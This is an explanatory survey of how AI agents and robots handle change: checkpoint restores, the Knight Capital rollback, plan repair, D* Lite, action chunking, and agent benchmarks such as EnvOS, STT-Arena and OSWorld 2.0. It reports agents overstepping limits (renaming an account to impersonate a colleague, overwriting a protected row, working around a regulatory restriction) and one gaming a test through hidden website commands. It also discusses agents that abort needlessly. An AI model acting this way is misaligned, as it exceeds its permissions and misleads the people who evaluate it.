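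### Restoring the agent's memory is not enough

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's conversation, plan and progress. After an error, the framework can restore a checkpoint and let the agent continue from there. This resets the agent's memory but doesn't undo the actions it has already taken. If the checkpoint dates from before a payment, the restored agent has no record of the payment and may pay again.

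Frameworks advise developers to prevent this by making tool calls safe to retry. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this advice fails when a restored agent words its request differently, because the server accepts the reworded request as a new payment. The paper also describes how a restored agent can reuse a credential it has already used up, such as a one-time approval. An attacker could exploit either problem.

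Zheng, Yang and colleagues reproduced both problems in an experiment and found similar reports from users of several frameworks. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes the evidence as a proof of concept and a survey of reported issues. This evidence shows that the problems occur but not how often.

The proposed remedy, ACRFence, keeps a record of irreversible effects. After a restore, the agent either gets the recorded result of a step it has already taken or explicitly starts a new branch of work. It is hard to recognise the same step when it is worded differently. A payment of £80 to "Acme Ltd" and another to "ACME Limited" might be one payment attempted twice, or payments for two invoices. The text alone isn't enough to tell which, which is another reason to give each step a fixed identifier when the agent plans it.

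Even when no payment is involved, restoring the agent's memory often doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues had a language model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of them. In 56 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. In a separate example, an agent that needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for information renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead. Restoring that agent's memory wouldn't have changed the account name back.

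### How an undo made Knight Capital's losses worse

On 1 August 2012, engineers at the American stockbroker Knight Capital tried to fix a software failure by removing their newest code, but this spread the failure to more computers. The SEC, the US stock market regulator, describes what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight had written new code for the router that reused a flag, a marker on orders that had once switched on a feature called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still stopped when it should.

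The router ran on eight servers. Feldman explains in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the case, that a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of them and nobody checked. When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders.

Knight's staff could see something was wrong but didn't know why. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Customers' orders still arrived with the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers as well.

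In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades involving 397 million shares. The SEC put Knight's eventual loss at more than $460 million. It also found that, before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Knight's engineers restored the old code, but it was no longer safe because the meaning of the flag on incoming orders had changed. To restore the earlier situation, they would also have had to stop the flagged orders. An agent that rolls back one part of a system likewise has to check that the old version still works with everything that has changed around it. When the cause of a failure is unknown, it is usually safer to stop the harmful activity first, in this case by disconnecting the router from the market. That wouldn't have reversed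 the trades already made, which had left Knight with several billion dollars' worth of unwanted positions.

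## Changing a robot's plan while it moves

A robot is carrying dishes from a kitchen to a dining room when someone leaves a trolley in the corridor. It has nothing to undo, and aborting would leave the table without dishes. It has to find another way to finish, preferably before it reaches the trolley.

### Repairing a plan or starting afresh

The robot can make a completely new plan from where it stands, or repair the old one by changing only the part that no longer works. Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that repairing a plan is not guaranteed to be less work than making a new one.

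In planning problems like those that STRIPS solved for the robot Shakey, even deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general. This is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a method that solves all such problems quickly. Deciding whether a new plan can keep at least k steps of an old one is also PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the old plan doesn't help.

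Trying to keep as many steps of the old plan as possible can make planning harder than starting from scratch. Nebel and Koehler proved that for some restricted problems, a computer can find a new plan in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For the same problems, working out how much of the old plan can be kept is NP-complete, even if the old and new goals differ by a single fact. No polynomial-time method is known for any NP-complete problem. The planner has to choose which old steps to keep as well as find new ones, and there are about a billion ways to choose steps from a 30-step plan.

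Nebel and Koehler conclude that a planner should have to keep old steps only when keeping them is important in itself. Otherwise, it should use the old plan as a source of hints.

However, worst-case proofs provide little information about typical cases. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared repair with fresh planning in experiments. It measured the distance between a new plan and the old one by counting the actions that appear in only one of them. If a repair removes one step from a robot's ten-step plan and adds two, the distance is 3. A fresh nine-step plan that keeps only four of the old steps has a distance of 6 + 5 = 11, although it is two steps shorter than the repaired plan.

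In the experiments, repaired plans stayed closer to the originals than fresh plans did, and the planner could produce them faster. Later experiments with plans that failed partway through gave the same result. However, the repair method did not always find the plan closest to the original. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* (2022) introduced the first method guaranteed to find it.

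A small distance between the old and new plans is valuable if a second robot is waiting at a door for the first, or a colleague has cleared a particular table. If nobody relies on the old plan, as in Tewari's model of the group itinerary, the robot can switch to the better plan.

### How D* Lite updates a route

A robot can also reuse earlier calculations without keeping any of its old route. Sven Koenig and Maxim Likhachev published a widely used method for this, D* Lite, in 2002. It searches backwards from the goal and stores the distance to the goal from each square of the map. When the map changes, it corrects only the distances that could affect the robot's best route.

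To find those distances, D* Lite keeps a second value for each square s, calculated from its neighbours:

rhs(s) = the smallest value of c(s, s′) + g(s′) over all neighbours s′,

where c is 1 for a move between free squares and infinite for a move into or out of a blocked one. The goal always has the value 0. If g and rhs agree, the square is up to date. Otherwise, it goes into a queue for correction.

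In this example, the robot started at B1, has reached B2 and is heading for B5. It can't move diagonally, and D* Lite has already calculated every distance:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **B** | 4 | 3 (robot) | 2 | 1 | 0 (goal) |
| **C** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The robot now sees a trolley on B3, and D* Lite updates the map as follows:

1. It sets the distance of B3 to infinity.
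2. B2 had a distance of 3 because its route went through B3. Its other neighbours all have a distance of 4, so its rhs is now 5. D* Lite sets g for B2 to infinity for the moment, so that no other square relies on the old value.
3. B1 had a distance of 4 because its route went through B2. D* Lite discards that value too. Otherwise, the robot might plan to go back to B1 and from there to B2 again.
4. The best neighbours of B2 are now A2 and C2, both with a distance of 4, so B2 gets a distance of 5.

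The robot's own square is now correct, and no square in the queue could offer a shorter route, so D* Lite stops. It has revised 3 of the 15 squares, and it leaves B1 unfinished because the robot doesn't need it. The robot can go through A2, A3, A4 and B4 to the goal in five moves. (In practice, D* Lite also estimates each square's distance from the robot to avoid calculating distances it doesn't need, so it may have to fill some in later.)

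The saving is greatest when the change is close to the robot, because few other distances depend on the squares there. If someone closes a door next to the goal, almost every distance changes, and a fresh search may be faster.

This approach works well for a robot crossing a floor but not for an arm with seven joints. A grid with 100 positions per joint would have 100⁷ cells, or a hundred trillion. Many arms therefore use a learned policy that predicts movements directly from camera images, so there is no map or list of steps to repair.

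### Why learned policies predict chunks

A large policy is too slow to choose every movement separately. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) worked with π0.5, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot 50 times a second. That allows 20 milliseconds per movement, but the model takes 76 milliseconds to run on a fast graphics card. So it predicts 50 movements at once, enough for one second of motion.

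Chunks also make the motion more consistent. A policy that chose a new action every 20 milliseconds might switch back and forth between two good routes around an obstacle, but within a chunk the robot follows one of them.

Executing actions in chunks makes a robot slower to respond to change, and the robot may jerk when it switches from one chunk to the next. A shorter execution horizon, meaning fewer actions carried out from each chunk, speeds up the response but adds more switches. A common compromise is to carry out about half of each chunk and discard the rest.

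### How long a robot takes to react

Suppose a robot makes one movement every 20 milliseconds and carries out 25 movements per chunk. Each inference (one run of the model from image to chunk) takes 100 milliseconds. The worst moment for the cup to move is just after the camera has taken an image.

If the robot waits during each inference, it has to finish the current inference (100 milliseconds), carry out the outdated chunk (25 × 20 = 500 milliseconds) and run a new inference (100 milliseconds) before it can react to the change. This takes up to 700 milliseconds. At 10 centimetres a second, the cup moves up to 7 centimetres in that time.

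The robot can instead start each inference 100 milliseconds before its current movements run out, so it never has to pause. On this schedule, it takes an image every 500 milliseconds. If a cup moves just after one image, the robot takes the next 500 milliseconds later and needs another 100 for the inference, so it reacts within 600 milliseconds.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, show that if changes come at random moments, the reaction time is equally likely to fall anywhere between one inference and the worst case. In this example, that gives:

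| Movements per chunk | What the robot does during inference | Average reaction | Worst reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Waits | 400 ms | 700 ms |
| 25 | Keeps moving | 350 ms | 600 ms |
| 5 | Waits | 200 ms | 300 ms |
| 5 | Keeps moving | 150 ms | 200 ms |

With 25 movements per chunk, computing while moving saves only 50 milliseconds on average. Shortening the horizon to 5 movements saves another 200 milliseconds. A shorter horizon would cause pauses, because 5 movements take as long as one inference. With a 5-movement horizon, a robot that waits for each inference to finish before moving would stand still half the time.

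Faster inference helps in every row of the table. Policies such as π0.5 start from random numbers and refine them into a chunk of movements, typically in about ten steps, and the robot normally waits for all the steps to finish. Lu and colleagues found that the earliest movements need less refinement, probably because the current image largely determines them. FASTER completes the first movement in a single step and sends it to the robot while still refining the later ones.

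*Catch Me If You Can* (2026) adds a small module that adjusts every movement within a chunk and takes 2 milliseconds to run. By the paper's formula, a robot with 20-millisecond movements would react after 12 milliseconds on average. All these figures measure when a movement *could* first reflect the change, not whether the movement is right or how long the arm needs to reach the new position.

### Real-time chunking step by step

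If a robot computes its next chunk of actions while moving, that chunk may not fit the movement already under way. For example, the old chunk might take the arm above an obstacle and the new one might take it below. Switching suddenly would jerk the arm, and averaging the two chunks could send it straight into the obstacle.

Black and colleagues solve this with real-time chunking. On their robots, each chunk has 50 movements, and a new inference starts every 25. With a typical delay of 6 movements, the method works like this:

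1. The robot takes a new image and starts computing a new chunk. It keeps moving, with 25 movements left in the old chunk.
2. The software estimates how many movements the robot will make before the new chunk is ready. To be safe, it uses the longest of the last ten delays, in this case 6 movements.
3. The robot is certain to carry out the next 6 movements of the old chunk, so the software fixes the first 6 of the new chunk to match them.
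4. Movements 7 to 25 also overlap with the old chunk, but the robot can still change them. The software pulls them towards the old ones with a weight that falls from 0.88 at movement 7 to 0.19 at movement 16 and almost zero at movement 25.
5. The old chunk ends there, so the policy generates movements 26 to 50 freely.
6. When the new chunk is ready, the robot switches to it at movement 7 and discards the rest of the old one.

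The technique comes from image editing, where a model fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest. Here, the fixed movements are the existing part of the picture. If they lead above the obstacle, the policy is likely to continue above it. The method needs no retraining, but the extra calculation increases the model's running time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

Black and colleagues first tested it on 12 simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing. It handled delays better than the other methods, and the gap grew as the delay increased. It always did better with a shorter execution horizon. Averaging successive chunks did badly even without a delay.

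They then ran 480 trials on real two-armed robots, which took 28 hours. The six tasks included lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable, folding clothes and making a bed. To imitate a larger model or a distant server, they added 0, 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay. Real-time chunking completed work just as fast with the extra delay as without it, while a robot that waited for each inference slowed down as the delay grew. At 100 milliseconds, the averaging methods shook the arms so much that they triggered the robot's protective stop. Real-time chunking was faster than waiting even after the researchers subtracted the pauses from the waiting robot's time, because the robot made fewer mistakes with real-time chunking.

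In these real-world tasks, little moved unless the robot moved it. The trials are good evidence that a robot can work smoothly with a slow model, but they don't test how well it responds when someone else moves the cup. The robot uses a new image only every 25 movements, so its worst reaction time is still about 620 milliseconds. The pull towards the old chunk may also slow a correction if that chunk was moving the robot towards the cup's old position.

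### What VLASH, DREAM-Chunk and PACE change

*VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) changes the hand position that the model receives. The robot's hand keeps moving between the moment the camera takes the image and the moment a new chunk starts. The movements in between are already planned, so the software can calculate where the hand will be when the chunk starts. If the hand is at 10 centimetres and will move 1 centimetre in each of the next three steps, VLASH gives the model a hand position of 13 centimetres.

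Models tend to rely on the image and make little use of the hand position, so VLASH needs some extra training. This training pairs one image with hand positions and movements from several slightly later moments of the same demonstration, so the model can predict the right movements only if it uses the hand position. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also train for delay in *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*. They choose delays at random and score only the movements that the robot would still carry out.

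In simulation with a delay of four movements, VLASH succeeded in 81.7% of runs, compared with 51.2% for a robot that switched chunks without correction. With VLASH, a real robot returned 11 of 20 table-tennis serves. The same model returned none when it waited for each inference, switched chunks without correction or used real-time chunking.

Tang and colleagues report that VLASH reacts up to 11.8 times faster than a robot that waits, cutting the worst-case reaction time from 546 milliseconds to 46. Most of that gain comes from starting a new inference as soon as the last one ends. A robot that computed while moving but took a new image only every 25 movements would still take up to 523 milliseconds to react. VLASH predicts only the robot's own position, so the model has to infer where the ball will be from an old image.

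*DREAM-Chunk* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a robot switch between chunks as it moves. The policy produces several chunks from the same image, and a much smaller model predicts what the robot should observe after each movement of each chunk. As the robot moves, the software compares these predictions with the latest observation and follows the chunk whose prediction is closest. Each comparison takes less than 10 milliseconds, so the robot can respond partway through a chunk without waiting for the large policy.

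In one test, a robot had to put a can into a box that a person moved just before the insertion. The robot succeeded in 2 of 20 runs when it followed a single chunk and in 13 of 20 when it chose among five chunks. With a single chunk, it failed to pick up the can in 9 runs and missed the box in another 9. With five, it always picked up the can but missed the box in 7 runs.

More samples also take longer to produce. Generating five chunks instead of one lengthened inference from 195 to 635 milliseconds, and the robot visibly paused. On a remote computer, success was 40% with ten samples and 35% with twenty. The switches mostly made small corrections to the same approach. In simulation, sampling more chunks helped much less when the demonstrations contained few recoveries from errors. If none of the sampled chunks reaches for the cup's new position, switching among them won't help.

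Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) noticed that people demonstrating a task usually slow down just before contact, such as when grasping or placing an object, and that policies copy this. Their method, *PACE*, calculates the speed of each movement in a chunk and ends the chunk at the first clear dip, so the robot gets a new image just before it needs to be precise but doesn't interrupt a long reach.

On 50 simulated tasks with 900 runs each, PACE succeeded in 64.2% of runs, compared with 57.8% for the best fixed horizon (25 movements). Two other adaptive methods reached about 59%. The method from *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) sets the horizon from the policy's internal attention. Adaptive Action Chunking samples several chunks and ends the current chunk early when the samples are inconsistent.

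On real robots, PACE raised average success to 70.4%, from 50.7% when the robot carried out all 50 movements of each chunk. But in the one real task where Nie and colleagues also tried shorter horizons, PACE succeeded in 88% of runs, and a fixed horizon of 5 movements succeeded in 87%. PACE's clearer benefit in that task was that it ran the model 85% less often.

PACE finds the dip in the robot's predicted motion, so it can't detect that the cup has moved. If the cup slides away during a fast reach, the robot carries on to the next predicted dip, or for a full second if there isn't one.

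### Are shorter horizons enough?

In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (November 2026), Li, Han and colleagues tested these ideas with objects that move by themselves. They used π0.5 throughout, on two simulated benchmarks and three real tasks: placing an object in a moving cup, grasping a rolling can and picking a red cube off a conveyor belt. They varied how far ahead the policy predicts and how many movements the robot carries out, and compared having the robot wait while the policy computes with having it keep moving. They also built versions of seven published methods, including FASTER and real-time chunking.

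Predicting about one second ahead worked best on both simulated benchmarks. The best execution horizon, the number of movements the robot carries out per chunk, depended on how long the policy had been trained. On the conveyor belt, a policy with 1,000 training steps and one with 5,000 both succeeded in 49% of trials with 10 movements per chunk. The 1,000-step policy rose to 71% with 5 movements, but the 5,000-step policy did best with 15, at 67%.

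The second policy barely moved the robot in the first few steps of each chunk. With a short horizon, the scene had hardly changed by the next inference, so the policy predicted the same slow start again and made little progress. Successful trials took 15.1 seconds and 61 inferences with 5 movements per chunk, compared with 8.6 seconds and 12 inferences with 15 movements.

Short horizons also worked poorly when the robot waited for each inference. With 10 movements per chunk, policies that waited succeeded in 20% of conveyor trials, while policies that computed during movement succeeded in 60% to 75%. A shorter horizon makes the robot wait more often, and the cube keeps moving during each wait.

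Smooth joins between chunks mattered as much as speed. Real-time chunking did as well as FASTER, although in a separate timing test its first movement came about 0.33 seconds after the image, compared with 0.10 for FASTER. The best method, ABPolicy, predicts smooth curves and fits each new one to the movements the robot has just made. When the robot carried out 30 movements a second instead of 20, success on the fast belt rose from 13% to 93% for ABPolicy and from 0% to 33% for FASTER. At the higher rate, the robot finished each chunk sooner, so the cube had less time to move before the next image.

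Adaptive Action Chunking never beat the best fixed horizon on the conveyor. Li and colleagues explain that disagreement between sampled chunks is a poor reason to look again, since the samples may disagree only because there are several good ways to grasp the cube, and may agree even when the cube is about to move away. The extra sampling also delayed the next chunk. The study didn't include PACE, which avoids the extra sampling, so PACE's value with moving objects remains unknown.

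Further training of the policy had mixed results. One method, which adjusts the random numbers used to generate each chunk, raised success on the hardest conveyor condition from 0% to 60%. Averaged over all conditions, it brought the success rate of the policy with 1,000 training steps to between 64% and 69%, but shortening that policy's horizon alone had given 71%.

Shorter horizons therefore help if the robot computes while it moves, successive chunks join smoothly and a new image leads the policy to a different movement, but they are not enough on their own. The evidence for these conditions comes from one base model and a few tasks, often with only 15 to 20 trials per setting, so the exact percentages could change. But other results also contradict the rule that shorter is better. In one of Nie and colleagues' simulated tasks, pressing a bell, success peaked with a horizon of about 6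 movements, fell by nearly 40 percentage points at 25 and rose again at 35.

Changing the horizon can't help if the policy has no good response to the new images. In one of Nie and colleagues' failed trials, a robot had to open a pencil case with one arm and insert a pen with the other. PACE gave the robot new images every 6 or 7 movements, but although the case was only half open, the policy kept pushing the pen towards it and never went back to open it fully.

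### Chunks of whole skills

A language model that supervises the robot's skills can supply the missing decision, such as going back to open the case. But consulting it before every step is slow and expensive. *ChunkAct* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups skills such as locating, grasping and placing into one routine that the model starts with a single call. The routine checks each stage before starting the next. If a stage fails, the routine stops and reports which stage failed and why, along with fresh observations. The model can then locate the object again, repeat part of the task or direct the skills one at a time.

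ChunkAct succeeded in 83.8% of runs on a benchmark that changes the instructions or swaps objects' positions before the task begins, and it averaged 8.3 calls to the language model. An earlier system that consulted the model before every skill succeeded in 78.8% of runs and averaged 24.2 calls. The routines succeeded in 57.5% of runs without a language model, so the model's decisions after failures still matter a great deal.

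The language model receives information about a change only if a stage fails. If someone puts a plate on the tray while the robot is reaching for the cup, the grasp can still succeed, and the robot may not detect the plate until it tries to put the cup down. With a triangle table, the robot would have detected the problem before the grasp. ChunkAct could do the same if each routine also checked the conditions of its later stages.

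## Tests of software agents in changing environments

A tester wants to know whether an agent notices that a clinic session has moved since the agent looked it up. The agent books the wrong session. It may have relied on a stale observation, but the fault may also lie in the test. Kadu and colleagues built EnvOS largely to tell these cases apart. A valid test has to meet four conditions, and if it breaks any of them, the result can look like the agent's mistake:

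| Condition | How a test can break it | Why the agent gets the blame |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saw the old value | The portal served the page, but the screenshot never reached the model | The agent guesses, and its wrong guess looks like reliance on the old location |
| The change came afterwards, but before the agent acted | The session moves only after the agent has booked it | The booking was right when the agent made it but no longer matches the record |
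| The task stayed solvable | The session moves to a place the user can't reach in time, and there is no alternative | Every agent fails, however carefully it checks |
| The grader scores the final state correctly | The grader still expects the old location | The grader marks a correct booking as wrong |

A test can also overstate how well an agent handles change. If the session moves before the agent first looks at it, the agent books correctly without noticing any change.

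EnvOS ties the change to the agent's actions instead of a clock. Once the application has served the old value, the agent's next relevant request triggers the change, and it can happen only once. Before any model runs, a script has to complete each generated task to prove that it is solvable. A deliberately limited script, such as one that never rechecks the record, has to fail, or the task would not test for stale observations.

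After each run, EnvOS checks whether the run was valid before it checks whether the agent succeeded. If the model's provider rejects a request, the researchers may replace the run, up to a limit they fixed in advance. If the agent uses up its allowed actions, the run counts as a failure. These checks and later audits uncovered 11 defects during development, seven of them in code that had already scored a model's run.

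### A reminder helped much less than the new value

In the clinic task, the agent has 48 actions to choose and confirm an appointment using mail, a calendar and a booking portal. After the agent has seen where a session takes place, the session moves without any announcement, but the agent can find the new location by reopening the session's page. In the insurance task, the agent has 40 actions, and the reimbursement limit changes before the agent works out how much to approve.

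The researchers varied only what the agent saw just before its final step. The clinic portal showed nothing extra, a reminder with a link to the session's record, or the same reminder and link plus the current location. The insurance application showed nothing extra or the current policy, but never the amount to approve.

| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
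|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

Opus 5 followed the link in only one of the 16 clinic runs with a reminder. Jiang and colleagues tested a warning in the prompt, which was similarly ineffective. Showing the location may work better because it contradicts what the agent saw earlier or because it saves the agent the steps of going back, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

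In the insurance task, Opus 5 looked up the policy again in all ten runs without being shown it. The instructions may have helped, since they refer to the policy in force at approval and the clinic instructions contain nothing similar. But Sonnet 5 had the same instructions and looked again in only one run of ten, and it applied the old limit in the other nine.

In the clinic task, Opus 5 had no warning that the session might move, so it didn't disobey anyone. A booking page that shows the current location at confirmation, or a commit guard that rejects a booking based on the old location, is more dependable than relying on the agent to check again.

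### How strong the evidence is

Each booking or claim ran once under every condition, so the researchers could compare the results pair by pair. In the clinic, showing the location instead of only linking to it turned 13 failures into successes and no successes into failures. If the two conditions were equally good, the chance that 13 differences would all point the same way is

2 × (1/2)¹³ ≈ 0.0002.

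Correcting for all twelve tests in the paper raises the p-value to about 0.003, which is still strong evidence. The difference between two successes with the reminder and none with nothing extra could easily be chance.

For Sonnet 5, eight pairs differed, all in favour of showing the policy. That gives a probability of 0.008, below the 0.05 threshold the researchers had set in advance, but the same correction raises it to 0.078. The researchers chose the set of twelve tests only after they knew the insurance results, so the correction is an added check, not part of the original plan. For Gemini, only five pairs differed. Even if all five agree, the probability can't fall below 0.0625, so this test was too small to be conclusive.

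The clinic experiment had no control runs in which the session stayed in place and nothing extra was shown, so it doesn't measure how much harm the change itself did. The 15 successes show that Opus 5 could handle the rest of the task. The results are a poor basis for ranking models because they come from two tasks in a simulated office, with one run per condition, and the models received their screenshots in different ways. The researchers also started clinic runs with Sonnet 5, but had completed only 21 of 51 by their deadline and drew no conclusion from them.

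### Testing the grader

Kadu and colleagues tested their grader on a mix of intact and deliberately damaged records of finished runs. Some damaged records, for example, made it appear that the change came before the agent saw the old value. In one round, a language model that had read only the rules and the record format designed the cases. EnvOS accepted all 10 intact records, caught 24 of the 26 damaged ones and reached no verdict on the other two.

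EnvOS did worse when a different AI agent designed the cases and wrote the program that produced them. It caught 25 of 39 damaged records but accepted 12 as clean, and it wrongly rejected 3 of 16 intact ones. Simple checkers that read only the raw logs caught 4 of the 39. The researchers dispute 19 of the verdicts the agent specified as correct, but they kept the original figures.

These results come from deliberate damage, so they don't measure how many ordinary verdicts are wrong. For the actual runs, a second scoring program matched the first on everything it could reconstruct, but the same team wrote both programs, and both relied on the same records.

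### When the user changes the request

InterruptBench, by Zou and colleagues, uses 165 tasks on shopping, map, discussion forum and similar websites. A language model rewrote each request as a first request and a later message that adds to it, revises it or retracts part of it. The two together mean the same as the original request, so the original answer key still applies. The agent carries out the first request alone. The researchers then replay that run, insert the message 60% of the way through and let the agent continue.

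A run succeeds if it satisfies the final request. Depending on the task, the grader compares the agent's answer with the correct one, checks which page the agent ended on, or runs a program that inspects the result. For additions, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about 50% of tasks within ten actions of the message and 55% within thirty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 44%, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 38%, and three models with downloadable weights reached 23% to 30%. All six models made most of their progress in the first ten actions.

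When the agents did not receive the message revising a request, they almost never satisfied the revised request. They did much better when the missing message was a retraction, probably because work that meets a stricter request often meets a looser one too.

With an added requirement, Haiku 4.5 took about as many actions but produced 44% more output tokens. The increase was greatest on tasks it failed with or without the requirement, where it kept making new plans but made no progress.

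No agent received the complete request at the start, so Opus 4.5's 55% success rate could mean that it adapts badly, or that it adapts well but would find many of these tasks hard even with the full request. Extra runs that gave agents the full request at the start would separate these two explanations.

### When the original plan stops working

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents replan after a change breaks their plan. In one example, an agent is buying the cheapest flight when the prices change. The benchmark's 227 tasks cover nine kinds of change. Before accepting a task, the researchers have one AI agent write a plan that ignores the change and another carry it out. The change must occur as intended, and the plan must then fail.

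For solvable tasks, small programs check the final state against a list of requirements. When a task becomes impossible, a language model judges whether the agent recognised this and told the user.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 35.4% of tasks correct. The best open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, got 32.2%. Even when models had eight attempts at each task and any success counted, none reached 50%. Models coped fairly well when a time window expired or a resource moved, but did badly when priorities changed order, a route became restricted, or one failure led to others. In a separate comparison of four models, removing the changes raised every model's score and altered their ranking, so a test in a fixed world is a poor guide to which model adapts best.

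Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found three recurring errors:

- The agent carries on with its old plan, for example by requesting a blocked route again and again.
- It sees that something has gone wrong but mistakes the cause. One agent treated a regulatory restriction as a technical fault and tried to work around it.
- It changes its plan and stops too soon. One agent successfully moved resources to where they were needed but never checked whether there were enough.

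A commit guard could block the first kind of action, but it can't correct a wrong diagnosis. To catch the third error, the agent needs to check after it has adapted, which it can easily forget to do because the last tool call succeeded.

### When the clock keeps running

In EnvOS, the change takes effect only at the agent's next request, however long the agent thinks. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a smartphone whose clock runs while the model produces its answer, so messages can arrive and deadlines can pass in that time. In one scenario, the agent has to update a calendar entry if a friend suggests a different time for viewing a property. In another, it asks colleagues who will order a cab and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

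The grader compares the agent's write actions (those that change something) with the ones in a solution prepared by people. It also checks that the agent's writes come in a workable order and at the right time. The agent can make any number of read actions. The grader's results matched human labels on 98% of 450 runs, compared with 72% for a language model acting as the only judge.

The published scores are for models from 2025, so they don't show what current models can do. On scenarios that require adapting to events, Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking succeeded in 42.1% of runs and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting in 40.4%. GPT-5 at that setting failed every run of the time-critical scenarios. When the researchers stopped the clock while models were thinking, its success rate on these rose to 34.4%, so slowness accounted for much of the failure. Some scenarios also need several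 actions at almost the same moment, but the test software ran only one tool call at a time.

Agents can also miss things that happen between two looks at the screen, as in DynaCU-Bench. Liu, Pan and colleagues built 149 desktop tasks around this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026). In one, a "Cache Error" message appears briefly, and the agent has to refresh the page before it can log in. An agent that misses the message keeps clicking "Login".

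### When messages arrive during long tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) describes a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In ten of them, emails or chat messages arrive while the agent works and change what it should do. The grader checks the final state against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task, and reports both the share of points the agent earned and whether it completed everything.

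On those ten tasks, GPT-5.5 earned 46.2% of the points and Claude Opus 4.7 earned 45.1%. Each model completed three of the ten but less than a fifth of the whole benchmark, so the raw scores provide no evidence that the tasks with messages were harder than the others.

Newer models do much better overall. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models an interface that combines code, the screen and the list of controls that applications provide for assistive software. The interface also rechecks the target or the window layout before each input. With it, Claude Opus 5 fully completed 35.2% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra earned 72.4% of the points. These totals don't show how either model handled the ten tasks with messages.

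In one of the ten tasks, the agent fills in a purchase order form according to a manager's rules. While the agent works, the manager allows an exception for a camera, then raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different supplier. The agent has to notice each message and correct any earlier entries it affects. Opus 4.7 kept the form intact but missed a late approval. GPT-5.5 edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. *OSWorld 2.0* reports the same weakness in other tasks. Agents treat incoming messages as background, and once a decision is part of their plan, they often don't revise it in response to later evidence.

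An agent can pass a test without dealing with the change. In a hotel booking task, a pop-up kept moving, so clicks aimed at its close button missed. GPT-5.5 found hidden commands in the website's code, used them to open the checkout page directly and received full marks. The researchers therefore reviewed runs from three models and labelled each difficulty as handled, blocked or untested. "Untested" means the agent either never reached the difficulty or found a way round it. Such a review also exposes faults in the grader. In a visa task, Opus 4.7 dealt with the central problem correctly but lost points because of how the grader processed its answers.

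### Needless aborts

An agent that abandons its task whenever anything changes is of little use, but most of these tests wouldn't distinguish it from one that ignores every change, because both fail solvable tasks. STT-Arena also includes impossible tasks, and an agent that declared every task impossible would get all of those right.

These tests also contain few benign changes. Every change in STT-Arena breaks the original plan, and every message in InterruptBench alters the correct answer, so an agent loses little by stopping to reconsider after every change.

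EnvOS includes runs in which an unrelated record changes. Opus 5 completed all three in the clinic task, and Sonnet 5 completed all three in the insurance task. Three runs are enough to check that the test works, but not to measure how often an agent aborts needlessly. An agent that gave up in 30% of such cases would still complete all three about a third of the time.

The "noise" scenarios in Gaia2 are more numerous. They add irrelevant events, such as spam emails, and make some tool calls fail. GPT-5 at its highest setting succeeded in 35.4% of them. But the success rate doesn't show why an agent failed the others. A spam email may have distracted it, it may have been unable to recover from a failed call, or the task may have been hard even without the noise.

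ShiftGuard's pairs of harmful and harmless changes would work better, although they mainly test guards rather than an agent's own judgment. Applying the same design to whole tasks would measure how often each agent goes ahead after an invalidating change and how often it stops after a harmless one.

### The quality of a pause or an undo

OSWorld 2.0 comes closest to scoring whether an agent pauses when it should. Six of its tasks require the agent to ask a simulated user for something. In one, a visa application, the applicant has to prove funds of $18,000, but the bank certificate shows only $12,000. Opus 4.7 filled in all nine questionnaires, stopped before the signature and asked for a new certificate. When the user supplied one, the agent noticed that it came from a hidden folder and had the same account number and dates as the old one, so it asked again. Across the six tasks, Opus 4.7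 earned 52.0% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 43.1%.

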